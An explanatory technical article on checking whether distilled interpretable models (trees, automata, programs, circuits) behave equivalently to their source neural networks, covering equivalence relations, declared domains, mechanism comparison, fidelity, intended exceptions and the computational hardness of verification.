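# Equivalence checking between a distilled interpretable model and its original network

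## Distilled interpretable models and why they must match the source

Equivalence checking means establishing whether two computing systems give the same output for every input that matters. Chip designers do it when they compare an optimised circuit with the design it came from. In AI safety, one system is a trained neural network, called the source network. The other is a distilled model, which is a decision tree, automaton, program or small circuit made from the network so that people can read it.

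A person can read a short program line by line but not a million numerical weights, so a program that stands in for a network is attractive as evidence about the network's safety. That evidence is only as reliable as the match between the two. If they differ on one input in a million, reading the program does not show what the network does in that case, and an adversary may search for that input.

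### Networks and distillation

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, its weights. It works in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, adds a constant to each sum and passes the results through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), defined as ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. A network with one hidden layer computes

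y = W₂ · ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

where x is the input, W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, and b₁ and b₂ are the added constants. In a classifier the entries of y are logits: raw scores, one for each possible answer. The highest logit gives the network's answer. Training adjusts the weights little by little to reduce the error on example data, and nobody writes down the rule that results.

A recurrent network processes a sequence, such as text, one item at a time and carries a hidden state, a list of numbers that serves as its memory. At step i it computes a new state hᵢ = f(hᵢ₋₁, xᵢ) from the old state and the current item, and then an output yᵢ = g(hᵢ). Transformers, the design behind current language models, use attention heads instead. For each position in the text, an attention head computes weights for the other positions it has access to and combines information from them according to those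 weights.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah compares a network's parameters to a compiled program that runs on an exotic virtual machine. Interpreting the network is then like reverse engineering software without its source code.

Distillation ordinarily means training one model to reproduce the outputs another model gives on many inputs. Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* presents this as an efficient way to give an initially weaker model most or all of a strong model's performance, possibly without also transferring the strong model's misalignment. In work on interpretable models, the term also covers extraction and rewriting, which derive the distilled model from the network's internals as well as its outputs.

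### Forms of distilled model

A decision tree is the simplest form to picture. For example, a network might have one input x and one hidden unit, with logit ReLU(x − 3) − 2, and answer "yes" when the logit is above zero. If x is 3 or less, the ReLU gives zero, so the logit is −2 and the answer is "no". If x is greater than 3, the logit is x − 5, so the answer is "yes" only when x is above 5. A tree that tests whether x is above 3, and then whether it is above 5, matches the network exactly.

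Suppose somebody trains a tree on the network's answers for the whole numbers from 0 to 10. The network answers "no" up to 5 and "yes" from 6, so a standard learning algorithm puts the tree's threshold halfway between, at 5.5. The tree then matches the network on every whole number, but it answers "no" where the network answers "yes" on every value above 5 and up to 5.5. Each of these values is a disagreement, an input on which the two models' outputs differ. How much these disagreements matter depends on the declared domain, the set of inputs over which somebody claims agreement. Here the claim is true over the whole numbers but not over the real numbers.

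A finite automaton has a fixed set of states and a table that gives the next state for each combination of state and input symbol. Two states are enough to track whether a string of bits has contained an odd number of ones, because a 1 switches between them and a 0 changes nothing. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, extracted that rule from a recurrent network with an automated method called MIPS, which then turns the automaton into a Python program.

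MIPS first searches for the smallest recurrent network that scores 100% on a test batch of 65,536 examples. It then changes the coordinates of the hidden state to simplify the weights, and rounds any weight within 0.01 of an integer to that integer. An exact change of coordinates preserves the network's outputs, but rounding can change them. Next, MIPS collects the hidden states that arise on the training data. If these form tight clusters or a regular grid, it labels each one with bits or integers and converts the functions f and g into look-up tables. A final search finds a short formula that reproduces each table.

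For the addition of two binary numbers, about ten thousand recorded hidden states fell into four clusters, which encode the output digit and the carry as one bit each. The resulting program is the addition method children learn at school. Each new digit is the exclusive-or of the two input bits and the carry, and the new carry is 1 when more than one of those three is 1.

MIPS produced a correct program for 32 of 62 such tasks. On one task, the search for a formula failed because a few integers in the look-up table were wrong. On tasks that required finding the most frequent digit in a list, the network stored its information in continuous quantities, so the assumption that it was a finite-state machine was false.

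Even the successful programs may not fully match their networks, because Michaud and colleagues scored each program on the task and did not compare it with the network on every input. For addition, two ten-bit strings allow 2²⁰ combinations, about a million, and a test batch of 65,536 can contain at most a sixteenth of them. Running both models on all million pairs would settle the question for that task. But other tasks in the set use lists of twenty integers, and even if each entry could take only ten values, there would be 10²⁰ lists.

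A sparse circuit stays closer to the original network because it is a subset of the network's own components and connections, which researchers claim carries out one behaviour. For example, given the text "After Anna and Tom sat down, Tom handed the menu to", a language model should continue with "Anna". In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, researchers traced this behaviour to fewer than thirty of the 144 attention heads, including heads that detect the repeated name and heads that copy the other name to the output. To run the circuit by itself, they usually ablate the remaining heads, replacing each head's output with zero, an average or a value from another input. The choice of replacement affects the result, so it is part of the distilled model's definition.

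The last form is a hybrid, in which code replaces some parts of the network and the rest runs as before. For example, some attention heads put nearly all their weight on the token (the word or word fragment) just before the current one. An engineer can replace such a head's attention pattern with one line of code that always selects the previous token. The original head and its replacement will behave almost identically on most text, but they can disagree because the original also puts a little weight on other tokens.

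### Rebuilding a network from its interpretation

One reason to distill a network into a readable model is to use that model as a stage in building a safer system. Beth Barnes set out this plan in *Reverse-engineering using interpretability*, posted on the Alignment Forum on 29 December 2021 (GreaterWrong, 2021).

Developers first train a large network that they have no reason to trust, then use interpretability tools to describe what each component does. They remove or correct anything in the descriptions that looks dangerous, such as a part that reasons about its human supervisors, and build a new model from the corrected descriptions. Each component of the new model is a small network trained to imitate a person computing the described function. In an image classifier, a low-level component would learn from human labels to detect whether a patch of the image contains an edge. A higher-level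 component would take descriptions of where the windows, wheels and car body are, and return the likely position of a car. The new model uses the untrusted network's decomposition of the task, which is the hard part to find, but doesn't need to keep any of its weights.

The rebuilt model fits its description because the developers trained every part to fit. Barnes acknowledges that this assumes supervised learning is trustworthy on new inputs from the same distribution as the training labels. Rare and adversarial inputs fall outside that assumption. Ordinary inputs may too, because each rebuilt component receives its input from other rebuilt components, and small early errors can give a later component inputs unlike any its labels covered.

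Running a small model in place of every neuron takes a great deal of compute, so Barnes adds a final step that distils the whole assembly into one large network. That network is opaque again, and it may not be equivalent to the readable assembly. Barnes therefore proposes keeping the assembly and running it on any example that somebody wants to check, which shows whether the two agree on that example.

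Barnes says the plan also requires understanding basically everything the network does, possibly more than an audit would. The right level of detail is hard to choose. A description at the level of single logical operations preserves performance but doesn't help people understand the whole, while a description in large blocks is easy to follow but hard to get right. The concepts inside the network may also have no human counterpart. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) cites a small transformer that learned modular addition through a Fourier transform, where a person would simply carry digits, and the common finding that single neurons and attention heads respond to several unrelated things. An interview that Rob Wiblin recorded in July 2025 presents Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, as having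 moved away from the hope of full reverse engineering toward the more modest aim of catching 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time. That could be a real help to monitoring, but a faithful rebuild needs much more. Barnes did allow for partial versions, in which developers leave a component as a black box if they cannot explain it but think it is probably safe.

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, want the finished product to contain no neural network. They divide the work into four tasks: discover the algorithm, write a specification (a precise statement of required behaviour), produce code that meets the specification, and prove that it does. Machine learning handles the first task, and people control the second with AI assistance. AI should take over the third and fourth, which Tegmark and Omohundro considered the hard ones in 2023.

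Tegmark and Omohundro argue that the network can be discarded after training because its advantage is in learning. A network's output varies smoothly with its weights, so training can follow the slope of the error, whereas a search through all possible programs has no slope to follow. Once training has found a good algorithm, the network is one of several parallel architectures that could run it, and they expect conventional code to run about as well. A language model could write that code directly, or automated interpretability tools could extract it from the trained network. Nobody would need to trust the AI that wrote the proof, because checking a proof is far easier than finding one. A checker for the formal language Metamath takes about 300 lines of Python.

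The expectation of no lost performance is the weaker part of this, because it assumes that the network contains an algorithm compact enough to extract. In *Provably Safe AI*, a talk given three months later, Tegmark (2023) suggests that most of a large language model's parameters store facts, and that researchers could separate these from the much smaller part whose properties are worth proving.

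The talk's worked example is the binary adder. Tegmark describes the proof as covering any numbers, but the version that Michaud and colleagues published covers strings of ten bits. They converted the Python program into Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and proved that the output equals ten-bit addition for every pair of such strings. The proof is complete for the program, or strictly for its Dafny translation, but it does not involve the source network, so it would hold even if the network added some pair of numbers wrongly.

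### Deploying the distilled model or using it as an explanation

Whether that gap matters depends on which model developers deploy. If they deploy the adder program and delete the network, the program's own behaviour matters, so a proof about the program is the right kind of evidence. A mismatch with the source may then mean that the distilled model does the job less well or lacks a safeguard that the source had. Some mismatches are intended, such as those caused by removing a dangerous component. A useful check therefore either compares the source with the distilled model before that change or separates the intended mismatches from the accidental ones.

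Barnes argues that in this setting, interpretation mistakes should show up as performance problems rather than safety problems. Suppose the tools misdescribe a wheel detector. The developers train a component to match the wrong description, the rebuilt classifier misses cars, and the test score drops. If they had only audited the original network, the same mistake would have left them with a false belief and no sign of the error. The argument is good for errors that affect common inputs.

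The argument that mistakes in interpretation show up as lost performance fails when the mistake concerns something rare. For example, a network that recommends drug doses might refer a case to a doctor when it involves a dangerous combination of medicines found in one prescription in 100,000. If the interpretability tools miss this mechanism and the developers rebuild the network without it, accuracy falls by a thousandth of a percentage point. A test on 10,000 random prescriptions would contain no such case about nine times in ten. The mistake is a safety problem from the start, but performance figures don't reveal it. The argument also doesn't apply to components left as black boxes, because the developers haven't rebuilt them from a description. It is weaker for the final distillation, because the new network can behave differently from the readable assembly on inputs that nobody compared.

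In the other arrangement, the source network stays in service and the distilled model is used to explain it. People read the tree or the program, find nothing alarming, and conclude that the network is safe. But wherever the two models disagree, nobody has examined what the deployed network does. This matters even when the distilled model gives the better answer, because the system still uses the network's output.

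Sharkey and colleagues cite a finding that image classifiers identify fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them. A readable model that tested for fins and scales would agree with such a classifier on photographs of anglers with their catch, but might well disagree on a fish in open water or an empty hand. The readable model could be an improvement as a replacement for the classifier, but it would be misleading as an explanation, and a test set full of anglers would not reveal the problem. Accordingly, when the goal is prediction, Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour "even on arbitrary inputs".

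No practical check shows that a distilled model agrees with a large source network on every input. Each check establishes agreement on some set of inputs and leaves the rest open, so a report of agreement needs a coverage claim stating which inputs, or what share of them, the check accounted for and under which assumptions. Testing, adversarial search, formal proof and exact translation differ greatly in which inputs they cover.

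## Defining when two models behave the same

An equivalence claim specifies a relation, a declared domain of inputs and a reference. The relation defines how close two outputs must be to count as the same. The reference is what the distilled model has to match, either the source network or a specification. Changing any one of these can make a true claim false. For example, one distilled tree matched its network on every whole number but not on every real number.

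In the formulas below, f is the source network, g is the distilled model, X is the declared domain, and fᵢ(x) is the i-th entry of f's output on input x.

### Relations between outputs

The strictest relation is f(x) = g(x) for every x in X. Eleftheriadis, Kekatos and colleagues (2022), in *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers*, point out that this is often too strong, since two classifiers can always choose the same class and still order the remaining classes differently. A common relaxation is ε-equivalence:

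‖f(x) − g(x)‖ < ε for every x in X

The double bars stand for a norm, which turns a list of differences into one number. The choice of norm matters when there are many outputs. If 1,000 outputs each differ by 0.01, the maximum norm gives 0.01 and the Manhattan norm, which adds up the differences, gives 10.

Top-1 equivalence ignores the size of the outputs and compares only the winning answer:

argmaxᵢ fᵢ(x) = argmaxᵢ gᵢ(x) for every x in X

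Here argmax means the position of the largest entry. Eleftheriadis and colleagues break ties in favor of the lower position. They also define a stricter version, which requires both models to give the same first k answers in the same order.

ε-equivalence and top-1 equivalence can come apart in both directions. Suppose the source gives the logits (2.00, 1.99) and the distilled model gives (1.99, 2.00). Each logit differs by only 0.01, well within a tolerance of 0.02, but the source chooses the first answer and the distilled model chooses the second. Now suppose the logits are (10, 0) and (3, 0). Both models choose the first answer, although their first logits differ by 7.

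A third measure compares probabilities. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing by the total. If p is the source's distribution over answers and q is the distilled model's, the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is

KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

It is zero only when the distributions are identical, and swapping p and q generally changes its value. For the two examples, the measures give:

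| | (2.00, 1.99) and (1.99, 2.00) | (10, 0) and (3, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest difference in a logit | 0.01 | 7 |
| Same top answer | no | yes |
| KL divergence | 0.00005 | 0.048 |

The KL divergence is almost a thousand times smaller for the pair that gives different answers. Both models in that pair assign each answer a probability close to 50%, so their probabilities barely differ even though the more likely answer changes. A distilled model with a very low divergence can therefore still reverse decisions, such as whether to refer a patient to a doctor, where the original network's probabilities are nearly even.

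If a distilled model is ε-equivalent to its source, so that every logit differs by less than ε, the two models choose the same answer on any input where the source's top logit exceeds every other logit by at least 2ε. In the distilled model, that logit falls by less than ε and every other logit rises by less than ε, so it remains the highest.

Two networks are top-1 equivalent over a region if they give the same top answer for every input in it. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) observe in *Revisiting Differential Verification* that this is usually unattainable over a large region after pruning, because removing some of a network's weights invariably changes its behaviour somewhere. They instead propose δ-top-1 equivalence, which requires the same top answer only where the reference network gives its top answer a probability of at least δ. At δ = 0.99, the top logit exceeds every other logit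 by at least ln(0.99/0.01), or about 4.6. The weaker requirement makes a meaningful claim possible over a large region, but it excludes every input on which the reference network is less confident, and these may well include rare inputs.

Sometimes only a few answers are of interest. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, defines agreement on a set T of candidate tokens:

argmax over t in T of fₜ(x) = argmax over t in T of gₜ(x), for every x in X

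One of Somani's tasks is closing a quotation, where T contains only the single and the double quotation mark. Two models can agree on T and still choose different next tokens. Suppose the source gives "the" a logit of 9, the double mark 6 and the single mark 4, while the distilled model gives them 1, 8 and 3. Both give the double mark a higher logit than the single one, so they agree on T, even though the source would continue with "the" and the distilled model would close the quotation.

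All the relations so far, apart from KL divergence, have to hold for every input in X. Match accuracy is a share instead:

match accuracy = (number of test inputs on which f and g make the same prediction) / (number of test inputs)

For sequences, the definition of matching behavior depends on what counts as one prediction. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) counts an input as a match only if the extracted program and the original model have the same top token at every position the model was trained to predict. The paper calls a program faithful if it matches the model on at least 90% of inputs.

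Researchers usually report KL divergence as an average over a dataset, which hides rare failures. If the divergence is 10 nats on one input in 10,000 and zero on all the others, the average is 0.001 nats. On that input, the distilled model might assign a probability of less than one in 20,000 to an answer to which the original network assigns a probability of 1.

Approximate relations also need not be transitive, as Eleftheriadis and colleagues note. With a tolerance of 1, an output of 0 agrees with 0.6, and 0.6 agrees with 1.2, but 0 does not agree with 1.2. This matters when developers first simplify a network and then turn the simplified network into a program. If ε-equivalence holds for each step with a tolerance of 1, the program's outputs are guaranteed only to be within 2 of the original network's. Top-1 equivalence is transitive, so it holds between the original network and the program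 if it holds for both steps on the same domain.

### Regression, classification and text generation

A regression model outputs a quantity, such as a drug dose, so the size of the error matters and ε-equivalence is the natural relation. The tolerance should depend on the application, because half a milligram may be trivial for one drug and dangerous for another. A classifier outputs a choice, so top-1 equivalence fits better. Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues (2021) recommend the same pairing in *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks*. However, matching the top answer is not enough if a later program uses the classifier's probabilities, for instance to send uncertain cases to a human reviewer.

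Text generation is harder because a language model reads its own output. It produces one token, appends it to the text and then predicts the next. Under greedy decoding the model always takes the highest-scoring token. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) compares two greedy outputs y and y′ by the position at which they first differ:

d = min{t : yₜ ≠ y′ₜ}

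After that position the two models are continuing different texts, so further differences no longer measure how the models respond to the same input.

Even a single network can diverge from itself in this way when its number format changes. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran the same language models on the same prompts in two 16-bit formats, BF16 and FP16, which round numbers differently. The outputs differed on 49 to 100% of prompts, depending on the model and the benchmark. On 100 school mathematics problems, a small model called TinyLlama gave different text on 59. The median gap between its top two logits was about 0.00001 where the outputs split and 5.9 in comparable cases where they stayed the same. For another model, Qwen2.5-3B, changing the format made a right final answer wrong, or a wrong one right, on 19% of the mathematics problems.

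Small differences have more chances to grow in longer answers. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested models under twelve combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size. For one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, the standard deviation of accuracy on a mathematics competition across the twelve combinations was about 9 percentage points in BF16 and zero with 32-bit arithmetic.

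An equivalence claim about a language model therefore has to specify the number format, and preferably the hardware, because the source network computes slightly different functions under different settings. These experiments also provide a baseline for judging a distilled model. If the source network reproduces its own text on only half of all prompts after a change of format, it makes little sense to reject a distilled model for matching that text equally often, unless the two disagree where the source gives one output a clearly higher probability than the others.

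We can separate the models' differences from this compounding by giving both models the same preceding text and comparing only the next token. If they are top-1 equivalent on every preceding text up to some length, their greedy outputs are identical up to that length. High match accuracy does not guarantee this. If two models agree on 99.9% of tokens and the disagreements are independent, they produce the same 1,000-token answer only 37% of the time.

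When a system samples tokens at random, the whole distribution matters, and KL divergence is the better measure. It adds up over the text, so an average of 0.01 nats per token comes to 5 nats over 500 tokens. A 500-token text sampled from the source model is then typically about 150 times less probable under the distilled model than under the source.

Exact agreement on tokens can also be stricter than the application needs. On a benchmark of programming problems, Du and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-3B wrote identical code in both formats only 26.2% of the time, but on 97.6% of the problems, both versions passed the tests or both failed. For generated code, passing the same tests may be the relation people care about, although weak tests can miss differences in behavior.

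### The declared domain and the reference

For numerical inputs, a declared domain is often a box that gives each input a lower and an upper bound. Another common choice is a small ball around a known data point, which covers slight changes to that point. Such balls cover very little of the input space, and Teuber and colleagues caution that they are not necessarily meaningful. For text, the domain may be all strings up to some length or an explicit list. Somani's largest verified circuit has a domain of 1,280 prompts.

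A claim of equivalence over a wider domain is more useful but also more likely to be false. For example, almost all possible greyscale images are noise, and two classifiers of handwritten digits will surely disagree about some of them. Those disagreements are harmless if the images come from a trusted scanner, but they matter if an attacker can submit any file. The domain should therefore depend on who can supply inputs to the deployed system, and a record of past inputs is a poor substitute.

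The domain of match accuracy is the probability distribution that its test inputs represent. The result estimates the share of future inputs from that distribution on which the models will agree, but it doesn't show whether they agree on any particular untested input.

Agreement with the source network and agreement with a specification are separate claims. The binary adder in the previous section had a proof against a specification but none against its source network. Somani draws the same distinction for circuits, noting that a circuit fitted only to a reference program may do the task correctly without reflecting how the original model does it. A distilled model that perfectly matches its source also reproduces all of the source's mistakes, as an explanation of a deployed network should.

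### Agreement in outputs and agreement in mechanism

Two models can give the same output on every input but compute it in different ways, so comparing their outputs cannot distinguish them. For example, to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, one program might sort the list while another counts duplicates.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes an explanation as a simplified model built to answer a chosen set of questions about a network. If all the questions are about inputs and outputs, several incompatible explanations may answer them equally well. Questions about interventions can rule out some of these. In the binary adder, researchers could copy the activity that supposedly stores a carry of 1 into a run where the carry is 0. If the explanation is right, the network's next digit should change as the program predicts. Interchange-intervention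 accuracy is the share of such predictions that come true. Even a high score doesn't prove that the explanation is unique, because an incompatible one may also score highly.

If two models provably agree on every input that a system can receive, either can be used to predict the system's behaviour, even if their mechanisms differ. But most evidence covers only a sample of inputs, so people rely on a shared mechanism to argue that the models will also agree on untested inputs.

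Ordinary distillation provides weak support for that argument. *Distilled Circuits* (Haskins and Adams, 2025) compared GPT-2 (twelve layers, 124 million parameters) with DistilGPT2 (six layers, 82 million parameters), which learned from GPT-2's outputs. In the main task, the input contains four rising numbers scattered through filler text, and the model has to predict the next number. Both models could do this. On average, the correct number's logit exceeded the logit of the last number shown by 6.12 in GPT-2 and by 3.75 in DistilGPT2.

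Internally, DistilGPT2 depended much more on a few attention heads than GPT-2 did. Haskins and Adams ablated heads with matching roles in the two models and measured how far the logit difference fell. Ablating the head that detects numbers reduced it by 33% in GPT-2 and 88% in DistilGPT2. The drops were 42% and 73% for the head that carries the numbers to the end of the text, and 35% and 78% for the head that helps find the next number. DistilGPT2 also seemed to have merged the work of two of GPT-2's later layers into one. It had no counterpart to a head that detects repeated items, or to a layer that pushes GPT-2 slightly toward the wrong answer.

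Haskins and Adams take this reliance on single components as a sign that distilled models may be fragile on unusual inputs. That is plausible, but ablation damages a network's internal components, so its results are only indirect evidence of how the network handles unusual inputs.

They also propose an alignment score for comparing mechanisms. It pairs each component of the larger model with the most similar one in the smaller model, then averages the pairs' similarities, reducing each by any difference in how much the two components matter to the task. Models that performed similarly did not necessarily have similar internals. On the number task, GPT-2 and DistilGPT2 scored 0.95 although their logit differences were 2.20 apart. BERT and its distilled version scored lower, at 0.89, although their logit differences were only 0.88 apart.

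Two models can also have a high alignment score and still give different answers, so the score can't replace comparing the answers directly. On sentences like the earlier one about Anna and Tom, GPT-2 and DistilGPT2 had an alignment score of 0.92, but GPT-2 favoured the right name by 3.26 on average, while DistilGPT2 favoured the wrong one by 0.29.

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) try to detect a shared mechanism without first describing it. They define two interpretations as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. Since nobody can list all those models, their algorithm, Congruity, creates variants by altering components that play no part in the behaviour. It then measures how often a model's internal representations are closer to those of its own variant than to those of the other model. If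 the two models share an interpretation, the variant should be closer only about half the time, and the score approaches 1; the score is 0 if the variant is always closer.

Sun and Toneva tested this on the list-checking task above, with lists of ten numbers. They wrote six algorithms by hand, four based on sorting and two on counting, and generated 100 networks for each. Networks with the same algorithm had high scores. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs with one sorting and one counting algorithm averaged 0.01. They also tested the task with two names. Earlier researchers had found that GPT-2 models use one circuit for this task and Pythia, another family of language models, uses a different one. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them.

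These results suggest that Congruity can distinguish mechanisms, at least where researchers already know which components belong to the circuit. But a shared mechanism does not guarantee equal outputs. The 600 networks in the list-checking test were each at least 96% accurate, so two networks with the same algorithm could still disagree on up to 8% of inputs. The comparison of language models used only 200 sentences, so, like an ordinary test set, it cannot rule out differences on rare inputs.

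### Fidelity to the network and accuracy on the task

Fidelity means how closely a distilled model reproduces its source. Eshbaugh (2025), in *"Faithful to What?"*, shows that a model with high fidelity can still perform poorly on the source's task. The paper uses R², a score that is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

Eshbaugh trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted a linear model to the network's predictions. The linear model had high fidelity, with an R² of 0.92 against the network's predictions. But its R² against the actual costs was 0.67, compared with 0.87 for the network and 0.78 for a second linear model trained directly on the costs.

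A fidelity of 0.92 leaves 8% of the variation in the network's predictions unexplained, and that 8% can contain most of what made the network better than a linear model. The linear model trained to imitate the network also copies any linear pattern in the network's errors, whereas the one trained on the costs is not fitted to those errors.

A second experiment shows how the declared domain affects fidelity. Eshbaugh trained a network on California house prices from the middle 80% of the income range and again fitted a linear imitation. Fidelity was about 0.65 both in the middle range and in the top tenth, but only 0.29 in the bottom tenth. The imitation predicted prices less accurately than the network in the middle range but more accurately in the top tenth, so fidelity alone was not enough to decide which model to deploy.

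These are linear imitations of small networks, and a closer match leaves less room for such gaps. For classifiers, the rate of disagreement sets an exact limit on the difference in accuracy. If the source is 95% accurate and the distilled model matches it on 98% of the same inputs, the distilled model's accuracy must lie between 93% and 97%. This limits the loss in average performance, but the 2% of inputs on which the models disagree could include every emergency in the test set.

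### Agreement with intended exceptions

If developers have removed a dangerous behaviour on purpose, full equivalence would mean that the correction had failed. The claim then needs a stated set of exceptions E and a specification S for what should happen there:

g(x) agrees with f(x) for every x in X outside E

g(x) satisfies S for every x in E

For example, a network might recommend drug doses but overlook a dangerous combination of two medicines. The developers extract a program from the network and add a rule that refers these cases to a doctor. Here E is the set of prescriptions that contain both medicines, and S requires a referral for each of them. Outside E, the program's dose must be within half a milligram of the network's. A larger difference for a patient who takes neither medicine is an accidental change, and a missing referral inside E is a failed correction. A single match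 accuracy figure would not separate these failures from the intended referrals.

The developers should fix E before they compare the models. Otherwise they can explain away any disagreement by adding it to the exceptions. E should also be as small as the correction allows, because only the specification constrains the distilled model inside it. If S required only "a dose below the legal maximum", the distilled model could recommend almost any dose in those cases.

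E is simple to write down when developers add a rule, but can be difficult to write down when they edit a network's interior. In Barnes's plan for rebuilding a network from corrected descriptions, removing one component might affect inputs that nobody can list in advance. One solution is to define E as the set of inputs on which the source violates the specification. The distilled model must then satisfy the specification everywhere and match the source wherever the source already satisfied it. This requires a specification precise enough for a computer to evaluate on any input in the domain. Such a specification is available for drug interactions, but not for a goal such as "does not deceive the user".

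## Why complete checking is hard in general

A sound checker never certifies a false claim of equivalence, and a complete one always returns an answer, given enough time. Running both models on every input is sound and complete when the domain is small enough, as with the ten-bit adder. But the number of inputs doubles with every added bit, so for most domains a checker needs a way to avoid trying inputs one at a time.

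### Testing from the outside

Suppose two models take n-bit inputs and differ on exactly one of the 2ⁿ possible inputs, chosen at random. A tester can run the models but can't look inside them. Until the tester tries the input where they differ, each query rules out only one input. No way of choosing among the remaining inputs is better than any other, so q queries find the disagreement with probability at most q/2ⁿ.

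For n = 64, which is eight characters of text, a billion queries succeed with probability 10⁹/2⁶⁴, or about one in 18 billion. At a billion queries per second, trying every input would take about 585 years.

The bound depends on the tester knowing nothing about where the disagreement is. Sometimes the weights give it away. On four-bit inputs, the hidden unit

ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 2)

outputs 1 on the string 1011 and 0 on the other fifteen. The signs of its weights (plus, minus, plus, plus) spell out that string. A 64-bit version would almost certainly survive a billion random tests, yet anyone who read the weights could write down the critical input at once. So the question is whether a checker with full access to both models can always do this well.

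### Exact equality of two ReLU networks

Complexity theory classifies problems by how fast the worst-case running time grows with the size of the problem. A polynomial-time method has a running time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the size, such as its square or cube. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a short certificate can confirm a "yes" in polynomial time, and coNP is the class for which one can confirm a "no". Whether two networks agree on every input is a coNP question, because a single input where they differ is enough to confirm a "no", whereas confirming a "yes" requires accounting for every input.

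A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class can be efficiently translated into it, and complete if it also belongs to the class. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any coNP-complete problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

For networks with real-valued inputs, a counterexample may be a poor certificate, since its coordinates might need very many digits. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, instead use as the certificate a record of which ReLUs are active and which output zero. Once that pattern is fixed, every unit computes a weighted sum, and linear programming can find a counterexample with that pattern, or show that none exists, in polynomial time. Trying every pattern is therefore a complete method, but it is practical only for small networks, because the number of patterns grows from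 about a million for 20 ReLUs to about 10³⁰ for 100.

*The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) shows that checking whether two ReLU networks are exactly equal over all real inputs takes polynomial time if they have one hidden layer. The problem becomes coNP-complete for any fixed number of hidden layers greater than one.

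The method for one hidden layer subtracts one network from the other, which gives a third network that also has one hidden layer. The originals are equal if this difference is zero everywhere. Each hidden unit bends along a single flat boundary, where its weighted sum crosses zero. The method groups the units that share a boundary and checks whether their bends cancel. If any bend is left over, the networks differ. If all of them cancel, the difference is a weighted sum of the n inputs plus a constant, and evaluating it at n + 1 suitable points shows whether it is zero. For example, take

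f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

g(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(−x − 1) − 1

In f − g, two units bend at 0 and two at −1, and each pair cancels. The difference is zero at x = 0 and at x = 1, so f and g are the same function. (Both just return x.)

This method fails with a second hidden layer, because the points where a second-layer unit bends depend on which first-layer units are active. The unit may bend only inside one tiny region of the input space, and the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

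To prove that the problem really is hard, Stargalla and colleagues build networks out of logical formulas. The satisfiability problem, or SAT, asks whether any assignment of true and false to a formula's variables makes the formula true. It is the standard NP-complete problem. Take the formula "not x₁, and also x₁ or x₂", and write 1 for true and 0 for false. Each of its two clauses becomes a penalty, which is 0 if the clause holds and 1 if it fails:

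p(x) = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂)

Of the four assignments, only (0, 1) has a total penalty of 0, and it is the one that satisfies the formula.

Real-valued inputs cause a complication. Four clauses can rule out all four assignments of two variables, and yet each of their penalties is 0 at (½, ½). The construction therefore adds a function T(x), also made of ReLUs, which is 0 where every input is exactly 0 or 1 and negative everywhere else. For n variables, the finished network is

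N(x) = ReLU(T(x) − p(x) + 1/(n + 1))

In the example, N(0, 1) = 1/3. If no assignment satisfies a formula, its network outputs 0 on every real input. A fast way to check whether N equals the network that always outputs 0 would therefore also solve SAT quickly. Under the exponential time hypothesis, a common assumption about SAT, the worst-case running time of this check must grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

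Keeping the number of inputs small does not fully solve the problem. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) gives strong evidence that, for networks with two or more hidden layers, no method has a running time bounded by a function of the number of inputs d, such as 2ᵈ, times a fixed power of the network's size.

Restricting the inputs to bits can even make the problem harder. *Property Testing of Computational Networks* (2025) proves that it is NP-hard to decide whether a small ReLU network always outputs 0, by encoding the partition problem, which asks whether a list of whole numbers splits into two groups with equal sums. Three hidden units are enough to show the idea. For the numbers 3, 5, 6 and 8, each group must add up to 11, so let

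s = 3x₁ + 5x₂ + 6x₃ + 8x₄ − 11

h(x) = ReLU(s + 1) − 2 · ReLU(s) + ReLU(s − 1)

When s is a whole number, h is 1 if s = 0 and 0 otherwise. On bit inputs, h therefore differs from "always 0" only when the chosen numbers add up to 11, as 3 and 8 do. Four numbers are easy to check by hand, but no known method is always fast for long lists of large numbers. The comparison is trivial over all real inputs because the bends in h don't cancel.

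### Equality within a tolerance

ε-equivalence is a separate problem with its own proof. Teuber and colleagues showed in 2021 that proving it over a given region of inputs is coNP-complete. They translated the problem of verifying a single network into the problem of comparing two, so comparison is at least as hard as ordinary verification.

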